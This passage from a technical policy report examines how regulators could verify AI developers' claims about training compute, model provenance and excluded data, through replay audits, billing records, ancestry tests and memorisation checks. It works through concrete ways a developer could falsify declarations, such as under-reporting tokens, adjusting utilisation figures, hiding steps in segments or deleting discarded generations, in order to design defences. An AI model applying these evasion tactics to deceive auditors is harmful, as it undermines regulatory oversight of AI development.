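where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce its output, which makes two operations. Working out the gradient takes about twice as many, so the total is six. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, and for these P should include only the parameters in use.

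The approximation is good when the inputs are right. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, compared it with a more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. The two results, 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.06 × 10^25, differ by about 6%. The hardware formula is more uncertain for an outsider because utilisation in language-model training typically ranges from 20% to 60%. The same chips running for the same time could therefore do three times as much work in one run as in another.

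The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate within 30%. This leaves some ambiguity near the threshold, because a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP before training could end up at 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the accepted error. By the end of training, however, the developer knows how many tokens it used.

### Why comparing estimates can miss a false declaration

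Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, so that a regulator can compare them. Across 23 pairs of estimates for published models, they found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. In earlier research that they cite, the estimates differed by up to a factor of 2, even where the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. Honest estimates can differ because, for example, chips may repeat calculations to save memory, which takes chip time but adds nothing to the total from the model formula. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

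It also acknowledges that this comparison can't detect fraudulent reporting. Both estimates use figures from the developer, who can adjust them to agree.

Suppose that a developer trains a dense model with 2 × 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens. The model formula gives

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the EU threshold. The developer declares only 7 × 10^12 tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^24 and puts the model below it. The true figure is 43% higher than the declared one. This exceeds the Commission's 30% margin but lies well within the factor of 2 by which honest estimates can differ.

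The developer can even tell the truth about its chips. If it trained on 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the run took about 69 days. By reporting 28% utilisation, which is also a normal figure, it can make the hardware estimate match the one based on the false token count, so a regulator comparing the two would find no discrepancy.

Using data from the cloud company that rents out the chips would at least take some of the inputs out of the developer's control. Cloud companies record how many chips each customer used and for how long so that they can bill for them. They also know how the chips were connected, and tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks suggest a large training run. Erben and colleagues point out that these records mainly give an upper limit on the size of a run, and more precise figures would require combining several kinds of measurement. In the example,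 69 days on 5,000 chips could mean anything from 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation to 1.8 × 10^25 at 60%. The threshold lies inside that range, so the billing records alone would not show whether the run exceeded it.

A regulator might also struggle to obtain the records. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues think access to records there could require new laws or voluntary cooperation. A developer could also split its training between several cloud companies, or use one in its own corporate group.

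### What replay adds

Replay lets the auditor check the number of training steps instead of inferring it from chip time. To support a compute claim, the transcript must form an unbroken chain from random initial weights to the model on sale. The auditor confirms that each segment starts where the last one ended, replays a sample of the segments, and counts the operations in a typical step. Multiplying the operations per step by the number of steps gives a total compute figure that doesn't depend on the developer's utilisation figure.

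If each step in the example used 10 million tokens, the real run had 1,000,000 steps. The developer has declared 700,000. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, its record has 7,000 segments. The developer must have hidden the other 300,000 steps within or around those segments.

The developer could spread the unreported steps evenly, so that each segment recorded as 100 steps contains about 143. An exact replay of any segment would then fail to match the developer's record. But an auditor who allowed a loose tolerance could miss the fraud, as happened in *SciCheck* with a cheat who had computed only 70% of a segment's steps.

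The developer could instead hide all 300,000 steps in one segment. An auditor who drew 300 segments at random would have only about a 4% chance of selecting that one. But the weights would normally move much further in 300,000 steps than in 100, so comparing the distances between checkpoints should reveal a jump. Spreading the steps across 70 segments would make each jump smaller but give the auditor about a 95% chance of drawing at least one of those segments.

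The developer could also leave out the earliest training steps and pass off partly trained weights as random ones. The auditor can rule this out by requiring the developer to generate the initial weights from an agreed random seed, then regenerating them and comparing the two sets. If the developer kept training after the record ends, the hash of the final recorded weights would not match the model on sale. Nor could the developer hide compute in larger batches, because the auditor runs the batches and can count the tokens.

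This makes a simple false declaration hard to sustain, but a determined developer could still try to spoof a transcript. Much of the research on spoofing concerns cheats who want to save computation. A developer trying to appear under a threshold has already done more training than it admits, and may be willing to use still more compute to fake a convincing record of a shorter run. An attack that researchers dismiss because it takes more compute than honest training could still be worthwhile for such a developer. Defences against spoofing therefore need testing against cheats willing to use a lot of compute.

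Replaying 300 segments would take about 10,400 chip-days at 40% utilisation, or 3% of the computing that the real run required.

### Compute outside the record

Even a perfect transcript of the weight updates can omit compute that counts toward a legal threshold. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP searching through possible continuations to choose each move, but only about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move. An auditor who replayed only the training steps would see less than 0.2% of the computation. AlphaGo Zero wasn't a general-purpose model, but reinforcement learning for language models also involves generating answers before training on them.

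Discarded answers are harder to account for because they leave no trace in the weights. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer uses a model of the same size to generate ten answers for each one it keeps, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter for every token kept, and training brings the total to 26. A developer that deletes the nine rejected answers and reports only the tenth would declare eight. Every training step would replay correctly, even though the developer had declared less than a third of the compute. Preventing this would require the developer to commit to a log of everything the model generated, and the auditor to check that log against chip use.

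Some compute falls outside the legal definition. A developer could train a very large model, use its outputs to train a smaller one, and declare only the compute used to train the smaller model and to generate any private data. Replay would confirm the declaration, which would be correct under the current guidelines. The larger model would need its own notification if the developer put it on the EU market.

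Replay can measure the compute used in each part of a training process, but auditors need a settled definition of which parts count before they can judge whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that a developer combines into a mixture of experts. They would normally count only the largest component, though they admit that developers could exploit this rule to hide compute. The Commission's guidelines appear to count all ten, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would also exclude the compute used to generate private synthetic data if other developers could reuse the data to train their models, whereas the Commission includes it.

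### Undeclared runs

Since replay can't reveal a run that has no transcript, a regulator looking for undeclared runs has to start from the chips.

Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify customers with access to large amounts of compute, much as banks must identify theirs. Regulators could also keep a register of large clusters and their owners, and protect employees who report hidden runs. Unexpectedly strong test results could prompt an investigation, though they can't establish how much compute a model used.

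A register would have to cover fairly small clusters. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days, and one with 5,000 H100s could do so in about 58 days.

After finding a developer's clusters, an auditor must still establish what ran on them. Over a year, 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 6.3 × 10^25 operations, enough for six training runs at the EU threshold of 10^25. The developer may say that it used most of this time to serve customers. To rule out a hidden run above the threshold, the auditor would have to check that claim closely enough to show that fewer than 10^25 operations were unaccounted for.

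Special hardware could make this accounting easier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. A group of such chips could certify that a model took less than a stated amount of compute, or that they had never hosted a run above a threshold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses similar ways of reporting compute and lists protection against tampering and the privacy of chip owners among the open problems. These are proposals for future chips, so a regulator couldn't use them to check a model trained on today's hardware. They also wouldn't cover computing on chips outside the scheme.

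### Whether compute should trigger regulation at all

Checking compute accurately is worthwhile only if compute is a sensible basis for legal duties. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that it is not. AI products increasingly combine several models with other software, and their capabilities depend partly on how much computing power they use when they run, neither of which training compute measures. A fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a regulator could easily keep it up to date.

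They also object to focusing on individual models, because some dangers come from how a company operates. It might fail to protect valuable algorithms, for instance, or to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. They would instead regulate large AI developers as companies, perhaps once their annual spending on AI research or computing reaches a certain level.

Developments in Europe support their point about outdated thresholds. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold despite calls from experts and governments. However, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among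 the year's priorities.

Erben and colleagues argue for basing legal thresholds on training compute. A developer can estimate compute before training a model but can test the model's capabilities only afterwards. Outsiders can check the figure at least partly from hardware records, without seeing the developer's methods. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. The researchers accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened, partly because post-training can add a lot of capability with little compute. They therefore propose reviewing the threshold twice a year and using it only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. For now, they recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

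This addresses the complaint about a fixed number better than the complaint about company-wide risks. Compute works reasonably well as a first filter when the law can also cover dangerous models by other means, and the AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold. California and Illinois already tie their heavier duties to a developer's revenue as well as compute.

The choice of threshold also affects how much verification a regulator needs. If a law applied to companies above a certain level of spending, financial auditors could do most of the checking, and no one would have to replay a training run to find out whether the law applied. A regulator might still want to replay runs to check claims about a model's origin, data or safety training.

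### When billing or energy records would be cheaper

Most compute claims don't need replay. A developer that declares 5 × 10^25 FLOP has already accepted the extra duties that the EU applies above 10^25, so finding that it used 6 × 10^25 would change little. For a company below the threshold, an auditor can sometimes use billing records to show that it had too little computing power to cross it. Training with 10^25 FLOP takes 116,000 H100 chip-days at peak speed, so a company whose total use was lower can't have trained a model above the threshold on those chips. The limit falls to about 58,000 chip-days if the company used 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed, because the Commission counts operations the same way at any precision. This check also covers undeclared runs if the auditor has records of all the company's chips.

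Energy records are less precise. An auditor can use them to estimate how long the chips ran, but still has to assume a utilisation rate, and a data centre's electricity meter also records power used for other work. Energy records are most useful when a developer owns its chips and no outside cloud company has billing records. An auditor using them might catch a declaration that is wrong by a factor of five, but would probably miss the factor of 1.4 in the example.

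Replay makes the most sense when a developer declares training compute between about half the threshold and the threshold, and the billing records don't rule out a higher figure. For the EU, that range is 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

Even then, the auditor could begin with a timing test. In the example, according to cloud records, 5,000 chips ran for 69 days, so the declared 700,000 steps would have taken about 8.6 seconds each. The auditor could ask the developer to time 100 steps on the same cluster, which would take ten minutes and about 35 chip-days. If a step took six seconds, the run had time for 1,000,000 steps, and the developer would have to explain what the chips did for the remaining 30% of the time. Hardware faults would be a weak explanation, since Erben and colleagues put the loss from frequent chip failures during Llama 3's training at only about 1%.

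The developer could still claim that its software was slower during the original run or that other work occupied the chips. It could also deliberately slow down the test. A suspicious result would justify the expense of a full replay audit but would not prove that the declaration was false.

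## Checking which training run a model came from

Regulators need to know where a model came from to decide who is responsible for it. In the EU, for example, a company that did most of a model's training could avoid duties by claiming that it had only modified someone else's model, and that the modification was below the one-third limit.

Other rules give companies a reason to hide that they built on an earlier model. South Korea's government funds a contest to build domestic AI models, and entrants must train them from scratch. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule*, the science ministry dropped Naver Cloud because its entry's vision encoder, the part that converts images into numbers, used weights Alibaba had trained for its open Qwen model. Naver Cloud replied that it had designed the architecture itself and could replace the encoder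 at any time.

A provenance audit must establish that the declared run produced the final weights, that the run started from the point the developer claims, and that customers are using the resulting model. A developer can be honest about one of these and lie about another. For example, Aguirre and Millet describe a provider that has an auditor certify one model and then deploys a different one, a switch that users cannot detect.

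### Checking the initial weights

For a run from scratch, the developer's software produces the starting weights with a random-number generator, which expands a short number, the seed, into billions of values. The auditor runs the same code with the same seed and compares the hash of the result with the hash in the sealed record. A developer can't find a seed that happens to produce a trained model, because a 64-bit seed allows only about 1.8 × 10^19 starting points, far fewer than the possible settings of billions of weights. But the auditor also has to read the code, since the code could ignore the seed and load stored weights from a file.

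The auditor can also measure the loss of the first checkpoint. An untrained language model assigns almost equal probability to each of the V tokens in its vocabulary, so its loss is close to ln V, or about 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000. If the first checkpoint has a loss of 2.5 on ordinary text, someone has already trained it.

If the developer says it started from another company's model, the auditor compares the first checkpoint's hash with the hash of the published file. A match identifies the file but not its history, which needs a separate record. If a model has several components, the auditor needs to check each one. For example, checking only the language model's initial weights would not detect Naver Cloud's borrowed encoder.

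From there the audit proceeds like any other replay, and ends by matching the last hash in the chain to the finished model.

A statistical test could link a trained model to its starting weights without replaying any of the training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a model's random starting weights leave a trace that survives training. The researchers took models trained on about 10 billion tokens and compared each one with its own starting weights. Every comparison gave a p-value below 0.01, which means that unrelated weights would match that well less than 1% of the time. They also report that the method works for models with 7 billion weights. An auditor could use it to catch a developer who starts from genuine random weights and swaps in another company's model partway through. But with a cut-off of 0.01, a developer who could choose the random seed for the starting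 weights after training would need to try only about 100 seeds to find one that passed. The developer therefore has to commit to the seed before training, or take it from the auditor.

### Connecting the final weights to the model in use

Companies often change the weights before they offer a model to customers, so the hash no longer matches. Many quantise the model, storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, to save memory. If the company discloses its conversion program, the auditor can run it on the audited weights and should get exactly the file the company uses.

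The same approach works for a merge, in which a developer combines the weights of several models, often as a weighted average. The auditor needs every merged model, a provenance record for each, and the proportions used. Later fine-tuning involves new training, so the developer has to extend the transcript and the auditor has to replay samples from the added part.

Statistical comparison can help when the developer doesn't disclose the conversion. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples a model's weights and compares them with those of known models, using a similarity scale where 1 means that the sampled weights are proportional. A 4-bit version of Mistral-7B, an open model, scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool also recovered the proportions of one merge to within 0.011 of the published values. However,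 fine-tuned versions of the same model often score 0.99 or more against each other, so a score of 0.998 can't show that the developer quantised the model without further training. A regulator worried about small changes, such as a backdoor, needs the exact conversion.

The auditor still has to establish that the company is running the approved file. It could inspect the servers, but the company could change the model the next day. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes questioning the service instead. The auditor repeatedly gives it ten tasks in four languages, each with a one-word answer, such as picking a random number, naming a colour or flipping a coin. It then compares how often each answer occurs with how often its own copy of the approved model gives that answer. The auditor can do this through an ordinary customer account, but the company could recognise these unusual questions and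 send them to the approved model while other customers get a different one.

Many services route requests between models, for instance by sending easy questions to a small one. The company would have to list every model behind the product and log which one answered each request. If it also used software that gives exactly repeatable answers, the auditor could pick past requests at random and rerun them on the approved weights. This would be harder to game than test questions, but the auditor would see customers' private requests, and the company would have to commit to the log before the auditor chose from it.

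### Signed build records

A trusted system could record training as it happens, as an alternative to re-executing it later. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that trains a model on a developer's behalf and issues a signed list of what went into it. The list includes hashes of the datasets, the base model and the finished model, along with the settings and the software environment. Anyone can check the signature with the platform's public key and compare a file with its listed hash. The researchers found that producing the record slowed training negligibly.

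The record is only as reliable as the platform. To protect the platform, the researchers let developers upload data and settings but not run their own code. Frontier developers would find this restriction hard to accept because they write much of their own training software. The prototype supports only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, and is not intended for production use. The researchers suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform.

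AICert, the prototype by Aguirre and Millet, relies on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers, instead of a neutral platform. When the machine starts, the system measures the firmware and other software so that a later check would reveal tampering. The chip then binds the training code and data to the resulting weights in a certificate. As of 2024, AICert worked only for fine-tuning, on Microsoft's Azure cloud and with publicly available data, and no third party had audited it. Vandendriessche and colleagues add that it gives only a coarse view of what happens during the run.

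A signed record can cover every training step with much less computation than replay, but anyone who compromises the platform or the chip can issue a false one. Like a hash of the base model, a signed record also can't show whose model the training started from. If a developer uploads a renamed copy of another company's model and fine-tunes it, the record will correctly identify the uploaded file but won't reveal that the model came from the other company.

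### Testing whether two models share ancestry

If a developer kept no suitable record of a model's training, an auditor can't replay the run or check a signed record, but can still compare the model with others. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses the order of a network's hidden units, the small computing elements inside each layer. This order is arbitrary, because shuffling the units together with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. The order comes from the random starting weights, and training normally preserves it. If two models started separately, there is no reason for unit 17 in one to resemble unit 17 in the other.

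The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match. It then measures how closely this pairing follows the original order. For independent models, the pairing is a random shuffle, so the auditor can calculate exactly how often a given result would occur by chance. This gives a p-value p_i for each of L layers, and the test combines them with Fisher's method:

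X = −2(ln p_1 + … + ln p_L).

For independent models, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom, so a large X is evidence of shared ancestry. Zhu and colleagues applied the test to Llemma, a mathematics model made by further training a descendant of Llama 2. Even after 750 billion additional tokens of training, the combined p-value was too small for the computer to represent.

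A developer can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after training. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that runs both models on sample text and pairs their hidden units twice, each time using a different set of signals. Shuffling the units reorders both sets in the same way, so the two pairings still agree if the models are related. This version works across different architectures and still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced individual layers with newly trained ones. But its false-positive rate is known only from experiments, whereas the first test's rate follows from a proof.

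Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use a property of models in which each block adds a correction to its input. They multiply the block's weight matrices to get a single d × d matrix M, and subtract the part that trained models have in common:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I.

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix. They compare what remains, block by block. Related models score close to 1 and independent ones close to 0. Shuffling hidden units doesn't change the score. They set the threshold at the highest score among independent models of the same shape. With n such models, they can guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 1/(n + 1), so an auditor would need 99 such models to guarantee 1%. There may not be that many independently trained models of the same shape as a large commercial model.

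All these tests require the suspect model's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires only query access to the suspect model and the order of the possible parent's training data. Language models retain recent training examples better than older ones, so if the suspect model assigns higher probabilities to text from late in the parent's training, it probably descends from that parent. An unrelated model should not show this pattern if the parent's developer shuffled the data. A regulator that already held one developer's training transcript could use it to test a competitor's service without seeing the competitor's weights.

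| Test | Access to suspect model | What else the auditor needs | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, order of hidden units | Weights | Weights of the other model, with the same architecture | Detected all 69 related pairs among 21 models |
| Zhu and colleagues, paired signals | Weights | Weights of the other model | Near-zero score for every related pair; scores for 141 independent pairs spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 |
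| Thakur and Khoury | Weights | Weights of the other model and of independent models, all the same shape | Separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly on two benchmarks with 97 pairs in total |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | 100–300 MB of weights for a 7-billion-weight model | Database of possible parents | Found 13 of 13 parents; no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Queries | The parent's training data and its order | p-value of about 10^−8 or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models |

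These results come mostly from small or medium-sized open models, and the benchmarks are too small to establish very low error rates. With no false matches in 107 pairs, for example, the true rate could still be almost 3%.

False accusations can be damaging. Around New Year 2026, the head of a Korean AI company accused Upstage, another entrant in the government contest, of building its Solar Open 100B model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His main evidence was a similarity of 0.989 between the models' normalisation weights, which scale the signals inside a network. Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026) reports Upstage's reply that these weights made up about 0.0004% of the model and that unrelated models were just as similar.

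The accuser had used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay close to it. If the weights in two unrelated models vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, their cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + 0.1²), or 0.99. Pearson correlation subtracts the average first, and it was close to zero for the two models in the dispute. Digital Today reported that Upstage also showed its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government. Upstage then passed the contest's first round, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. Replaying a few segments of the training run would have been stronger evidence than the logs, which a company can invent.

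A similarity score between two models is hard to interpret without scores for unrelated models. Critics of Huawei's Pangu model reported that it had a correlation of 0.927 with Alibaba's model. Bin Adil and Aamir note that people argued about this figure for days until someone showed that unrelated pairs typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Their tool therefore reports the range for unrelated models next to every score, and gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

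### Catching a false claim of training from scratch

Suppose a company says it trained a model with 7 billion weights from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, but it actually took another company's open model of the same size and trained it on 200 billion more tokens.

Of the ways to catch this, an ancestry test would take the least computing. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes on a laptop to compare a model of this size with its database of 37 base models. The further training would probably not hide the connection, since Zhu and colleagues detected Llemma's ancestry after almost four times as much further training. If the company had shuffled the hidden units, the auditor would need a test that withstands shuffling, but it would still take far less computing than a large replay.

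Replay would also catch the company, and the compute required depends on how it lied. The declared run would take 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 2,400 H100 chip-days at 40% utilisation. With 4 million tokens per step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, the record has 5,000 segments, each of which takes about 12 chip-hours to replay. The company did only a tenth of the declared training, so it had to invent about 90% of the segments. Two segments drawn at random would both be genuine only about 1% of the time, so replaying two, which takes one chip-day, would almost always expose the company unless its invented segments could pass replay.

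A smarter company would declare only the 200 billion tokens it really used. Only one of the record's 500 segments would then be false, the one in which random weights turned into the copied model. An auditor who replayed ten segments at random would have a 2% chance of finding it. But the weights would jump in that segment, and the loss would fall from around 11 to 2 or 3 within 100 steps, so an auditor who looked at the checkpoints would know which segment to replay.

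A regulator should start with an ancestry test and use replay when the test is inconclusive or the suspected parent isn't available. If a company stole unreleased weights, for example, the auditor would have nothing to compare its model with, but could still check the initial weights and replay the run without knowing whose model the company copied. Thakur and Khoury's test gives the same score whichever model came first, but dated commitments can show who copied whom. A developer that committed to its checkpoints months before the other model existed can prove that it had them first.

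### Distillation

A company can also use distillation to copy much of what another model (the teacher) has learned without copying its weights. The new model (the student) can start from random weights, and a re-run can reproduce every training step exactly as recorded. A distilled model could therefore satisfy the Korean ministry's rule, which, as The Korea Herald describes it, requires developers to reset the weights and train them from scratch.

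Ancestry tests based on weights won't reveal distillation either. Zhu and colleagues define a distilled model as independent of its teacher if it was trained from its own random starting weights. Thakur and Khoury included nine distilled models in their benchmarks, and their test correctly classed all of them as unrelated by weight. That is the right result for a regulator deciding whether a company reused another's weights, but not for one deciding whether a model was developed independently.

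If a student model learned to match a teacher model's probabilities for each possible next token, the training transcript must contain either those probabilities or the code that ran the teacher. But if the student learned just from the teacher's written answers, the transcript may contain only ordinary-looking text. The auditor would have to ask where each dataset came from and require the developer to keep records of any model that generated it.

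The auditor could also test whether the teacher generated text in the student's training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues repeat the last part of a model's training, about 1%, with the data in a different order, then check whether a text is more likely under the original model than under the retrained copies. This can identify the model that produced a text from as little as a few hundred tokens. The auditor would need the teacher's training records, and for a teacher trained with 10^25 FLOP, each copy would take about 2,900 H100 chip-days at 40% utilisation. A match would not prove deliberate distillation, because text collected from the web will also include answers from the teacher that other people have posted online.

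## Checking that excluded data stayed out

### What developers say they leave out

EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works to mine them for patterns, unless the rightsholder has opted out. A publisher can opt out by using a file on its website to tell web crawlers to stay away. A developer that says it respects opt-outs is claiming that its training data contains nothing from sites that had opted out when the developer collected the data.

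The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks them to describe how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

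A rightsholder can't use the summary to find out whether a developer trained on a particular work. Large companies have to list only the top 10% of the websites they crawled, ranked by amount of content. They give the amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The European Commission also says its AI Office, which enforces these rules, will not check whether a developer used specific content.

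Many summaries fall short of even this. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries in January 2026, none from a major developer. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had found 39 by August, when enforcement began. No developer had listed the websites it crawled. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter out illegal content, a statement that no audit could prove false.

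Claims that personal data was excluded from training often follow a request or an order to delete it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many cases require a company to erase data about them, and a data protection authority can order it to. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026), draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board confirm that the GDPR applies to web scraping for generative AI. In the United States, a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' photos. After an order like this, a company may claim that it built its new models without the deleted data.

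Claims to have filtered out dangerous biology or weapons text, such as OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss, have a weaker legal basis. Much of this text is lawfully published research, so it falls outside the EU template's question about illegal content. The AI Act requires developers to reduce the risks of models that pose systemic risk, and a filtering claim probably matters in law only when a developer cites filtering as one way it has done this.

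### Searching the declared data

An auditor can find excluded material that is still in the declared data without replaying any training. The developer hands over the dataset it committed to. The auditor recomputes the Merkle root to confirm that the dataset is complete, then searches it. If the search finds a novel that was supposed to be excluded, the step records show whether the model trained on it.

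The auditor can check a claim about filtering by rerunning the filter. If the developer says it removed every document that its classifier scored above 0.5, the same classifier should score no document in the committed data above 0.5. The auditor should also try a classifier of its own, because a developer's filter can work as described and still miss many of the documents it was meant to remove. Running a classifier takes little compute compared with training. One with 100 million weights needs about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to process 10 trillion tokens, or 0.02% of a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

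For opt-outs, the auditor also needs to know where and when the developer collected each document, and whether the site had opted out by then. The developer could commit to the web address, the collection date and a copy of the site's opt-out file along with the text. A search by address would still miss an article that another site had republished without an opt-out, so the auditor has to compare the texts as well.

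Searching for exact passages misses copies with small changes. If a copy of a 1,000-word article differs from the original in every 20th word, an auditor who looks for matching runs of 50 words will find none. The auditor can instead split both texts into overlapping runs of five words, and divide the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs across both. The 50 changed words affect about 250 of the 996 runs, so the texts share about 746 out of 1,246, a similarity of 0.6. Unrelated articles would score close to zero. Methods of this kind can work on very large datasets, since developers already use them to remove duplicates from training data.

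A translation or thorough paraphrase shares almost no word sequences with the original. To find these, the auditor can use a language model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings, even in different languages. This search also produces many false matches, such as two journalists' independent reports of the same event, so a person has to read the matches.

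A match makes the claim false only if it falls within what the developer promised to exclude. Copyright protects an author's wording more than the underlying facts, so it may permit a loose paraphrase, though a translation usually needs permission. A statement about someone's illness is personal data in any wording, and translating instructions for growing a dangerous virus doesn't make them less dangerous. To make its claim checkable, a developer should therefore specify whether it excluded particular files, particular texts or all information on a subject.

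### Finding undeclared data by replay

If the developer trained on excluded material and left it out of the record, searching the record won't find it. Replay can reveal it, because the extra text changes the gradient at the training step that used it. With exact replay, a single undeclared sentence is normally enough to cause a mismatch. If the check tolerates small differences, much more undeclared text could go undetected.

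The auditor also has to pick a step that used undeclared data. Suppose 100 of a run's 1,000,000 steps did, scattered at random. By the detection formula for random sampling, the auditor must replay about 3% of the steps for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, this takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

| Steps with undeclared data, out of 1,000,000 | Chance of detection if the auditor replays 1% | Chance if the auditor replays 3% | Share to replay for a 95% chance | Computation for a 10^25 FLOP run |
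|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 95% | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 26% | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | 3% | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |

These figures apply when the auditor can start from a state just before each chosen step. If checkpoints are saved only every 100 steps, the 3% figure still holds when the 100 affected steps all lie in different segments between checkpoints. If they all lie in the same segment, replaying 3% of the run has only a 3% chance of finding them.

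A training step with a batch of 10 million tokens has room for about 75 full-length books, so a developer could hide a small pirated library in one step. But a model generally retains more from text it trains on repeatedly, so a developer that wants its model to learn the material well has a reason to repeat it. Spreading the repetitions over many steps makes the fraud easier to catch.

### Testing what the model remembers

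In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, introduced the test that compares each checkpoint with the data the model had supposedly just trained on. They measure how well a model with weights W has memorised a text d as

M(d, W) = L_val(W) − L(d, W),

where L(d, W) is the model's loss on the text, and L_val(W) is its average loss on texts that the developer held back from training.

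Researchers trained a model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint after each 1,000-step segment. On average, the model's memorisation of a segment's data was highest at the end of that segment, then faded. An auditor can therefore test whether the checkpoints fit the declared data in the declared order. The researchers found the same pattern in open models with up to 1 billion weights. It was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. Testing 1% of the data in every segment takes about 1.3% of the original run's computation.

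An auditor can also use memorisation to estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The auditor measures how much the memorisation of each text rose during a segment, and finds the level that 10% of the held-back texts fall below. If the developer trained on the declared texts, few of them should fall below that level. If 4% do, the developer could have skipped at most about 40% of the segment's data (4% divided by 10%). This is only an upper limit, so the auditor would use a high value as a reason to replay the segment.

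Choi and colleagues derive the random order of the data from hashes of the dataset to stop a developer from training on one dataset and declaring another. Any change to the dataset changes the required order, which then no longer matches the checkpoints.

These tests are much worse at detecting data that the developer added. When the researchers added 50% more data to one segment, the memorisation test showed no difference, because it covers only the declared texts. The weights did move noticeably further than usual in that segment, and they also moved further when the researchers added only 5% more data of a different kind, code from GitHub. A modest addition to a few segments would escape both tests. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, and that it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

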